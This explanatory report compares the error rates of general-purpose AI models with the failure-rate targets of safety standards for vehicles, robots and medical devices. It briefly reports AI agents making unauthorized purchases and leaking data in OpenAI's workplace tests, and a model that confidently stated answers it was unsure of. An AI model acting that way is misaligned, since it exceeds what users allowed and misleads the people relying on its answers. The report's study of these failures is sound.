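# Failure Rates of General-Purpose AI Models in Vehicles, Robots and Medical Devices

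## What changes when a general-purpose model controls a machine

General-purpose AI models, which researchers call foundation models, learn from very large collections of text and images, and developers then adapt them to many jobs. They run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they can also interpret a car's camera images, choose a robot's next step or help run a medical device. Companies already use them in cars and robots. All of these models make mistakes, and how many are tolerable depends on what the output controls. People accept the error rates of chat assistants in a setting that has protections most machines lack.

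Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an empty street, and a chat assistant describes a woman with a stroller. The user looks again, sees no woman, and moves on. If a model driving a car at 100 km/h makes the same mistake, the car brakes hard, and the driver behind has a second or two to respond. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a driving model detects people who are not there and issues an improper control action. The model also picks a gas station that has closed and plots a route against the flow of traffic. All of these errors are hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or that the model's input does not support. For machines, the survey widens the term to include decisions that sound plausible but would have undesired effects in the world.

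### Four places for a model in a machine

A foundation model can talk to the user, perceive the surroundings, plan, or produce the motor commands. Its role determines which steps, if any, come between a wrong output and a movement.

A model that only talks to the user does not control the machine. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about a drive, such as which objects are in view and why the car is about to take a particular action. Its developers added out-of-scope questions to the training data to teach the model to decline them, and in testing it treated a question about the best tourist spots in London as out of scope. A false answer can still mislead a driver, or a nurse who asks a device about an alarm, but it has no physical effect unless someone acts on it.

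In the perceiving role, the model turns camera images into a description of the scene that other software acts on. Researchers showed driving scenes to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, without training it for driving. GPT-4V identified dangerous situations and suggested driving more cautiously in them, but it had difficulty recognizing the state of traffic lights. If such a model wrongly reports a green light, the planning software cannot detect the error unless the designers gave it a second source of information.

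Planning models choose what to do and leave the movement itself to other software. In DiLu, a system that its developers tested in a driving simulator, one module looks up similar situations from past drives and writes them into a prompt. A language model reasons through the prompt in text, and a separate decoder converts the result into a single decision such as "turn right" or "accelerate". SayCan, a planner for robots, adds a check on whether the robot can do what the language model proposes. For each skill that the robot has, SayCan multiplies two probabilities,

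score(skill) = P(the language model names this skill next) × P(the robot succeeds at it now),

and picks the skill with the highest product. If the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 but the robot is across the room and has a 0.1 chance of success, the score is 0.06. "Go to the sink", at 0.3 and 0.9, scores 0.27 and wins. Agent-Driver, a planner for cars, has a different check: when its proposed path would hit an object, the language model has to revise the path. In a short study its developers found no invalid outputs with this step in place. Such a check depends on perception, of course. A pedestrian whom the perception software missed cannot trigger a revision.

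When a general-purpose model produces a machine's motor commands itself, there may be nothing in place to block them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2026, describes one common way to build a VLA. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text and builds its output from small units called tokens. They reassign the tokens it uses least to stand for robot actions. They then collect recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, each with camera images and a description of the task, and train the model further until its action tokens reproduce the recorded movements. Other designs attach a separate network that generates the actions. The attraction of both designs is that the VLA keeps some of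 the original model's general knowledge, so a robot can respond to "tidy the kitchen" in a kitchen that nobody programmed it for.

Many of the systems in the survey are research prototypes from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs often merge perception, planning and motor commands in one network, so ordinary software has fewer intermediate results to inspect.

### Error, failure, hazard and harm

A wrong output is an error, and most errors hurt nobody. An error can lead to a failure, then a hazard, then harm. In the example of the car, the error is the report of a woman on an empty road. The failure is what the machine then does wrong, in this case braking hard for no reason. A hazard is a state of the machine that can lead to harm, such as a car that has nearly stopped in a fast lane with another car close behind. Harm is the collision and the injured neck. The sequence can stop at any step. Other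 software may discard the report because the radar shows nothing, the road behind may be empty, or the following driver may brake in time.

Whether a failure is dangerous depends heavily on the surroundings. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, robot foundation models typically succeed at around 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and the institute expects them to succeed at no more than about 80% outside the laboratory. Its examples of failure include a robot freezing, destroying a fragile object and colliding with a person. These failures count equally in the benchmark score, so the number of failed tasks is a poor guide to danger.

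A robot can complete its task and still endanger people, for example by swinging a hot pan past someone's face before it delivers a cup to the table.

### What protects the user of a chat assistant

Time to check the output is the most obvious protection against a model's errors. A user who asks about a drug dose or a train connection can compare the answer with the package leaflet or the timetable before acting on it. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 28 meters every second, so it travels about 56 meters during a two-second check. The car works in a control loop: sensors record the scene, the model produces a command, the car moves, and the sensors record the changed scene. Conditions on the road determine how quickly each cycle must finish.

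A chat user also decides what to do with the answer. The Physical AI Safety Institute calls this a bottleneck, since a chatbot has no effect on the physical world until a person acts on what it says. People do follow bad advice, but their decision is one more chance to stop an error before it causes harm. When a model outputs steering angles, the person decides whether to switch the system on, and after that can at best intervene.

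Users can delete a bad paragraph and restore an earlier version of a file. According to Barez, a failure of judgment in text produces a typo or a false fact, but one in the physical world may be irreversible.

Software agents that send email or spend money already lack part of this protection, and their developers have restored some of it by making the agents ask first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes a test of this approach. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications, gave them ambiguous instructions that invited mistakes, and counted outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorized purchases. When OpenAI added a policy stating when to pause for the user's approval, the rate of these outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate of unauthorized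 transactions alone fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Such a pause takes an office worker a few seconds. A robot about to throw away a box of papers or a pump about to start a new infusion can also wait for approval, but a car halfway through a left turn cannot.

How much protection is lost depends on the machine's speed and the model's role in it. A slow robot with a planning model can show a person its plan before acting, but a VLA that corrects a grip many times a second moves too fast for anyone to approve each correction.

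### How often chat assistants are wrong

Developers publish several error rates for chat assistants, with different denominators. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not state the denominator. The benchmark probably concerns false statements about the model's own abilities more than facts about the world, because the post also describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than its predecessor to misstate its capabilities, which is close to the ratio of the two benchmark rates (2.9).

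The number also changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next day, according to archived copies of the post examined in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the system card omits even the number of test items. The difference between 2% and 4.2% hardly matters to someone choosing a chat assistant, but a factor of two is large for an engineer who has to show that a machine stays below a numerical limit. Without the number of test items, the engineer cannot tell whether chance explains the difference.

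A model can also decline to answer a question, and how readily it does so strongly affects its error rate. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has one score for factual recall and another for how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on recall but 15th at avoiding such wrong answers. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. In a chat, a model can safely reply "I don't know", but a controller has no equivalent reply. If no command arrives, the machine carries on with the last one or stops, and either can be the wrong thing to do, as when a drone stops its motors and falls.

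A failure rate can vary several-fold depending on what is counted. Aigazine, reporting on the system card for OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, gives 0.8% for incorrect claims but 5.8% for responses with at least one major error. Longer responses have more chances to contain a mistake. If every claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims would contain an error about 5.8% of the time, since 1 − 0.992^7.4 ≈ 0.058.

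Developers or benchmark makers selected the questions in all these tests. For a measurement closer to public use, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took common questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven chatbots and AI search tools. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. NPR, the US public radio network, covered the findings a week later in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*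 (McQue, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Unusually, the voting study separates dangerous errors from other errors. Only 5.9% of the answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This figure is the counterpart of a hazard rate, and it means that a little over two in five of the wrong answers could have done damage. The researchers examined answers but did not follow voters, so the rate of harm is unknown.

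Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a study by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The two figures should not be expected to agree, because the studies asked different questions and tested different products. Forum AI also counted any factual error, while the 13.9% covers voting logistics only. An error rate for chat assistants is meaningful only if the questions, the product and the rule for counting errors are given with it.

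### How developers decide that a model is good enough

No developer appears to publish a rate of factual error above which it would hold back a chat assistant. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page with test results for the company's models, lists hallucination tests among its evaluations, which it describes as "one part of our decision making" without giving a passing mark.

Developers do publish comparisons with their previous models. For the Astra system card, OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the results are not error rates for normal use, because the cases are unusually hard, but concludes that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic similarly reports in the card for Claude Sonnet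 5 that hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Developers also disclose problems in models they release. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic told users that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure of.

OpenAI does set thresholds in advance for dangerous capabilities. Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards at that level even for use inside OpenAI. These thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how often it fails, so a model far below them could still give one voter in ten the wrong date.

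So chat assistants never had to meet an absolute standard for error rates. Each model had to improve on the last, and users dealt with the remaining mistakes themselves. Many people evidently find this acceptable. McQue cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit behind the voting study, finds it unacceptable, at least for elections, and argues that systems that cannot get simple facts right should not be providing them.

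The developers' method is defensible for chat. Uses vary so much that a single limit would be too strict for brainstorming and too lax for medication advice, and users can check answers more carefully when the stakes are higher. The method is harder to defend when users can't check the output. An improvement from 12.2% to 4.2% is real progress, but it doesn't establish whether 4.2% is tolerable in a machine that moves. Safety engineers set the limit based on the possible harm, using graded requirements called integrity levels.

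### Why a rate per answer is not a rate per hour

Engineers often state limits for machines as a dangerous failure rate, which is the number of hazardous failures per hour of operation. A chat assistant's 4.2% is not directly comparable with such a limit, because the two rates are based on different events and have different denominators. Comparing them therefore does not show that the model is millions of times too unreliable, although it may be for some uses.

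A person might ask a chat assistant ten questions in an hour, while a controller that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000. If 4.2% of those commands were wrong, the controller would issue about 1,500 wrong commands an hour. Most would probably have no noticeable effect. A slightly wrong steering command, for example, lasts a tenth of a second, and the next one can correct it. A chat assistant's error rate counts every wrong answer, however minor, whereas a dangerous failure rate counts only the failures that create a hazard.

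Errors in a control loop also come in runs. If low sun makes a model see a pedestrian who isn't there in one camera frame, the sun is still low in the next thirty frames, and the model repeats the error. These repeated errors amount to one failure. The effect is worse across a fleet, because cars with the same model can misread the same kind of scene in the same way. A percentage score on a set of unrelated questions does not measure such runs.

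Finally, error rates on test questions cannot be converted directly into failures per hour, because the questions are not sampled from normal operation. OpenAI's flagged conversations are difficult by design, whereas an hour of highway driving is mostly easy, with a few difficult moments at unknown intervals. Robot benchmarks also leave out how often the robot acts. A robot with a 90% success rate fails six times an hour if it performs one task a minute, but only about once every 100 minutes if it performs one task every ten minutes. Nor does the success rate distinguish dropping a towel from hitting a bystander. The conversion therefore requires other data on how often difficult situations arise, how often the machine acts, and how serious its failures are.

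## How safety engineering sets a tolerable failure rate

Engineers who design brakes, flight controls and infusion pumps begin with the harm a machine could do and work back to a failure rate they can accept. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems from the late 1990s, describes the general version of this method. Many industries have their own version, such as ISO 26262 for cars.

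None of these standards guarantees zero harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting.

### From a hazard to a target

Safety engineers begin by listing the ways a machine could become dangerous, leaving out failures that are merely inconvenient. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) contrasts an engine that cuts out on starting, which only annoys the driver, with a wheel that comes off at high speed.

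A hazard nobody has identified gets no target failure rate, so a gap in the list of hazards can invalidate all the later calculations. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace the failures of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not cover every hazard. They attribute none of the accidents to software that failed to meet its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed after flight software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with.

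Carmakers then rate each hazard on three scales: severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries); exposure, from E0 to E4; and controllability, from C0 to C3. Exposure is how often and for how long the car is in situations where the failure would matter, and controllability is how much control someone needs to correct the failure, as the parts supplier Aptiv explains in *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

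A car may brake hard for a woman who isn't there. A team might rate this hazard S3 because a truck behind could kill someone, E4 because people drive on highways so often, and C2 because most drivers behind would brake in time. The ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. If the team decided that few drivers could react in time, a C3 rating would raise the level to ASIL D.

Two competent teams could disagree about that last rating. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the US road safety agency, compared six standards and concluded that exposure and controllability ratings would benefit from more experimental data. If a car has no driver, nobody on board can correct a failure, so any rating that relied on the driver has to rise.

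IEC 61508 reaches a target by a more arithmetical route. Engineers estimate how often the dangerous event would happen without protection, decide how often they can tolerate it, and add a safety function to make up the difference. In an example from Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a dangerous situation arises once a year and the safety function fails on one demand in 200:

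hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand = 1 × 0.005 = 0.005,

or one hazardous event in 200 years. If that is tolerable, 0.005 becomes the function's target, and the target falls within one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

A SIL applies to one specific function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, so a language model cannot have a SIL of its own. At most, a manufacturer could build a SIL 3 function that includes a language model.

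### The limits and their units

Each SIL has two ranges, and the choice between them depends on how often the machine needs the function.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (1% to 10%) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (0.1% to 1%) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ (0.01% to 0.1%) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
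| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ (0.001% to 0.01%) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to an emergency shutdown that a chemical plant hardly ever needs, and the right-hand column applies to steering, which operates continuously. The limits in the two columns are equivalent at one demand a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours (8,760), so a function that is needed once a year and fails on one demand in ten fails about once in 100,000 hours. This rate, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is the upper limit of SIL 1 in the right-hand column.

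A function with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would run for about 11,400 years, on average, before it failed dangerously. In a large fleet, however, such failures do happen. Ladkin estimates that all the copies of a car component may together run for about 10 billion hours. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lowest rate that anyone may claim under IEC 61508, they would have about ten dangerous failures.

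ISO 26262 gives limits for car electronics in FIT, or failures in time, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Texas Instruments (2020), which makes chips for cars, lists the limits as follows.

| Level | Limit in FIT | Limit per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
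| ASIL D | 10 | 10⁻⁸ | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The percentages describe the circuit's design. A high single-point fault metric means few faults can cause the hazard on their own, because other parts catch them. A high latent fault metric means few faults can stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous. The hourly limit is an average over the equipment's operating life, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains.

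Aviation has the strictest of these limits. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour on average, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The derivation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The limit is therefore a round number that regulators found workable rather than a measured value.

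The aviation rules require more than a low probability of failure. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that its failure would not be catastrophic. An aircraft flown by one neural network with no backup would fail this requirement even if the network had a perfect test record.

### Random faults and design faults

Chips wear out, solder joints crack, and radiation flips bits in memory. Manufacturers can count these random faults across thousands of identical parts and calculate a rate per hour. A software mistake, by contrast, is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the situation that triggers it occurs. Engineers call this a systematic fault, and they rarely have a rate for it.

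Many of the limits in the tables cover only random hardware faults. The hourly limits in the machinery standard derived from IEC 61508 apply to dangerous random hardware failures, as the equipment maker Pilz explains in *IEC 62061*. The FIT limits for cars also concern random hardware failures, and ISO notes that the hardware part of ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance, meaning how well the electronics do their job when nothing is broken. If every chip in a car works perfectly but the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the error does not count toward the limit of 10 FIT.

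For software, the level mainly determines how strictly the developers have to work. Lundteigen explains that IEC 61508 highly recommends certified tools and programming languages with strict checks at all four levels, and adds systematic checking of error-prone language features at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Aviation also relies on qualitative controls for software development, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2023). Van Eikema Hommes suggests measuring software risk by severity alone, as aviation's software standard does, and doing the same in other cases that lack a valid failure probability.

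Engineers disagree about whether strict development delivers the failure rates in the tables. Ladkin points out that nobody has shown a link between a particular development technique and a particular level of quality. He reports that typical safety-critical code has about one error per thousand lines and that some organizations achieve one in 25,000, but that engineers can rarely predict what a given error will do. He adds that many thoughtful engineers consider the standard's SIL requirements "irrecoverably flawed". The aviation record counters part of this criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby find no accident of a modern aircraft in which the software failed to meet its requirements, although developers mostly used code reviews, analysis tools and testing. The process as a whole therefore seems to work for conventional software, even if nobody can say how much each technique contributes.

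### Setting a model's error rate beside a SIL

A model's hallucinations are systematic faults, because they can occur when all the hardware is working. Although language models choose their words partly at random, their errors are unlike the wear of a chip, because the error rate on one road is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

GPT-6 Astra's 4.2% on OpenAI's hallucination benchmark does not qualify it for SIL 1, even though SIL 1 allows a function to fail on between 1% and 10% of demands. A demand is a dangerous situation in which the function has to act, and answering a benchmark question is not one. More importantly, SIL 1 also depends on how developers specified, wrote and checked the function, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

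Developers could not supply this evidence for current general-purpose models anyway. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, does not permit AI. Developers of ordinary safety software write down what it must do and check the code against that description. A trained model's specification is implicit in its training data, and nobody can review the model's workings line by line. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reports that none of the people he knows working on the standard's next edition see how a deep neural network could meet the software requirements, and that many of them are working on separate rules for such networks.

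An engineer can compare the target with how often the complete function creates the hazard, from all causes, in the conditions where the machine will work. For the braking car, this is the number of dangerous false braking events per hour of driving, including the effects of the model's errors, the other sensors and the hardware. The engineer also needs to know how much confidence to place in that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how sure anyone can be that it is safe, and they regard the usual tests of learned models, such as random testing, as giving very low confidence.

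The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability. Instead, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), it accepts particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. Regulators might treat a learned model the same way and require particular protections around it instead of a probability that nobody can support.

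### Where the thresholds come from

People must first decide what risk is tolerable before the method can turn it into a target. The National Academies describe this decision as a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, with different answers in different settings. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline passenger does today, and the tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military use. A limit that is too strict holds back useful inventions.

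In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", a 1969 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics for existing activities to infer how much risk people accept. He concluded that they accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

Starr also proposed limits for nuclear power, quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). His upper bound was 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about equal to the ordinary risks of living. His design target was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The quoted passage also gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million.

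British law adds a duty to keep reducing risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Asquith held that an employer may stop only when the time, trouble and money needed to avert a risk are greatly out of proportion to it. Engineers call this rule ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and IEC 61508 includes guidance on it. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures are impracticable or grossly disproportionate in cost. For members of the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as Starr's, and the lower limit at 1 in a million.

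Accepted risk is an unreliable basis for a threshold. When Ladkin wrote in 2008, more than 5,000 people a year died on German roads, or about one person in 15,000. Germans kept driving, so under the definitions in IEC 61508 the risk counted as acceptable and the roads counted as safe, even though the police and the state were campaigning to reduce the deaths. Starr's method has the same weakness, since people put up with many risks that they would vote to reduce.

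### Fixed thresholds or the human record

General-purpose models have added urgency to an old disagreement over whether a machine that takes over a person's task should meet a fixed limit or only do less harm than the person did.

Khlaaf and Myers West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, argue that foundation models should meet fixed thresholds like those that already apply to other safety-critical technology, such as those in the SIL table. They write about military AI but warn that low standards there could spread to civilian systems. Where AI has no agreed threshold, they want the public and its representatives to set one. Following Starr, they would limit technologists to measuring the risk.

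Khlaaf and Myers West would assess AI models as technical systems, by the harm that can follow when they fail, rather than against average human performance. They note that Starr and his successors did not compare machines with human error, because people could not have replaced the systems in question. The comparison is more natural for models that automate human work, but these models fail in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict.

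They also reject general benchmarks as evidence for a specific use. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test exists for vehicles in general. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, noting that the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. This argument is hard to fault, because a model's score on puzzles or trivia is little evidence of how it will handle a wet road at dusk. People who favor the human benchmark can accept the point too, because comparing a model with human drivers also requires driving data.

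The best statement of the opposing view is probably *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They modeled American road deaths if automated cars were allowed on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because people kept dying in ordinary cars during the wait.

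This is a strong argument against perfectionism, even though models fail in strange ways, because a death counts the same whether a drunk driver or a model's error caused it. But unpredictable failures make past results a weaker guide to the future. Drivers' habits change slowly, while a software update can change every car in a fleet overnight, so a car that was 10% safer last year may no longer be.

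The average human driver is also a lenient standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a machine can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive adult.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer known for his work on automated vehicles, raises the further objection that a lower average can hide new harm, or harm that falls unfairly on some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and the automated cars that replace them kill 40 of each. Total deaths have fallen by a fifth, but twice as many pedestrians die. Starr's distinction makes the result look even worse, because the pedestrians, unlike the passengers, did not choose the new cars.

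Supporters of the human benchmark can answer much of this objection by requiring that no group be worse off. But it takes longer to show that a small group's risk has not risen, because small groups suffer few deaths in any one year.

Public opinion may be stricter than either the average or the group-by-group test. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident that a human driver initiated. American drivers cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a hundredfold stricter standard would allow one per 10 billion. A democracy may decide to hold out for that standard, but it should know that doing so would sacrifice many of the lives in the RAND calculation.

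The case for fixed thresholds also has a gap, because nobody ever set one for driving. ISO 26262 covers a car's electronics, but human drivers have needed only a license. Anyone who wants an absolute limit for the whole task has to invent it, and the obvious starting point is the current failure rate of human drivers. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades. Companies are already putting these models into cars and robots, so some standard will apply in the meantime, even if nobody has debated it.

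IEC 61508 doesn't always help set a tolerable failure rate, because it starts from the risk without protection, which is unknown for some tasks. Ladkin gives the example of air traffic control. Modern air traffic has always had controllers, so there are no statistics on how often aircraft would collide without them. The same is true of much skilled human work that robots may take over.

Much of the conflict between fixed targets and human comparisons disappears when each is used for the tasks it suits. A brake controller or an infusion pump's dose limit has no useful human counterpart, and engineers already know how to set a fixed target for it. Adding a language model to the system is no reason to relax that target. For a whole task such as driving, the human safety record is a sensible minimum, with separate checks for pedestrians and others who never chose the risk. A rule like ALARP would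 go further and require the manufacturer to install a cheap monitor if it would prevent more deaths, even in a car that is already safer than the average driver.

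## Approval rules for road vehicles that use learned models

A carmaker that uses a learned model to detect pedestrians works under two kinds of rules. Engineering standards, which are mostly voluntary, describe how to develop the car and collect evidence that it is safe. Governments decide whether anyone may sell the car or use it on public roads, but they rarely set a failure rate it must meet.

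### Detecting a pedestrian at night

Suppose a car must detect a pedestrian on an unlit road early enough to stop. Five standards apply to different parts of this requirement.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed camera chip or a programming mistake that makes the software process an old image instead of the latest one. According to the summary in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), developers have to specify what the software must do, test each unit and then the assembled software, and control later changes. But the standard doesn't cover a case where every part works as designed and the neural network still misses a man in a dark coat, because nothing has malfunctioned.

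ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs without any fault, because the function is inadequate or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a man in a dark coat on a wet, unlit road is a triggering condition, a situation in which a weakness of the design creates a hazard. Developers look for such conditions, choose their own limit on acceptable risk, and turn that limit into a testing target for each type of scene. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists principles that can justify a limit, such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and "positive risk balance", which means that the safety benefits outweigh any new risks.

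A SOTIF analysis can also find a hazard that the ISO 26262 ratings understate. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyzed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on suitable highways. If the perception network mistakes an unsuitable road for a suitable one, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. The ISO 26262 analysis gave this hazard no ASIL because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis rated it S2 for severity, meaning severe injuries, and C2 for controllability, which was enough to require further assessment of the remaining risk. The engineers then assumed, for the sake of the example, that this risk was too high, and added a requirement for different kinds of sensors to confirm the type of road. Similarly, a carmaker might give pedestrian detection a low ASIL because the driver is watching the road, but missing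 a pedestrian in a dark coat would still be a SOTIF hazard.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI, with particular emphasis on data. For detecting pedestrians at night, the developers would specify what the training and test images must contain, including children, wheelchair users and rain on the lens. They would also check the labels, keep the test images out of training, and watch for new kinds of error after the car goes on sale.

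ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the whole automated vehicle. A car whose neural network misses one pedestrian in a thousand could still meet its safety requirement if a thermal camera detects nearly all of those pedestrians, or if the car drives slowly enough on dark roads. Developers divide the requirement among such measures and then test the complete car.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers might claim, for example, that the car hits pedestrians at night no more often than a stated limit. They would support the claim with sensor tests, simulations and road data, and would also have to address reasons to doubt it, such as every test pedestrian having walked upright. UL 4600 sets no pass mark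 for driving, so two companies can comply with very different limits.

### Where a foundation model fits badly

These standards work best for a network that a carmaker has trained for one job on data it collected itself. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but the developers know what form the output takes, usually a box around each person. A vision-language model describes the scene in open-ended text. It might call a man in a dark coat a shadow, a statue or someone waiting for a bus, and the developers would have to decide which of these descriptions should make the car brake. A vision-language-action model that outputs a trajectory may have no separate pedestrian detection to test, in which case the developers can only test whether the car slows down.

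Training data is another problem because a carmaker that licenses a foundation model often cannot find out how many night scenes the model was originally trained on, or whether it was trained on the carmaker's own test images, which would make the test score too high. The carmaker can record new test images and document the driving data it adds, but it still would not know what the original training data contained.

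Updates to a learned model are harder to check than updates to conventional software, because further training can change how the model handles every scene. When engineers change conventional software, they can usually work out which functions the change affects and retest those. An update that improves a learned model's detection of cyclists could make it worse at detecting pedestrians at night. The developers can repeat all their tests, but the distance driven with the old version is weaker evidence about the new one. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad limit their statistical results to the period between significant updates.

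A carmaker can still build a safety case around such a model, probably by relying on other sensors and on firm limits on what the model can command.

### Who approves the car

The table shows what the main sets of rules require before a car goes on sale or into service. All of these governments can also act after an incident, but the US federal government relies almost entirely on this power.

| Rules | Who decides | Numerical failure rate | Safety case |
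|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer | None for driving | Not required |
| EU, driver assistance | A national authority | None | Authority audits the safety documents |
| EU, fully automated driving | A national authority | Indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Authority audits the safety documents |
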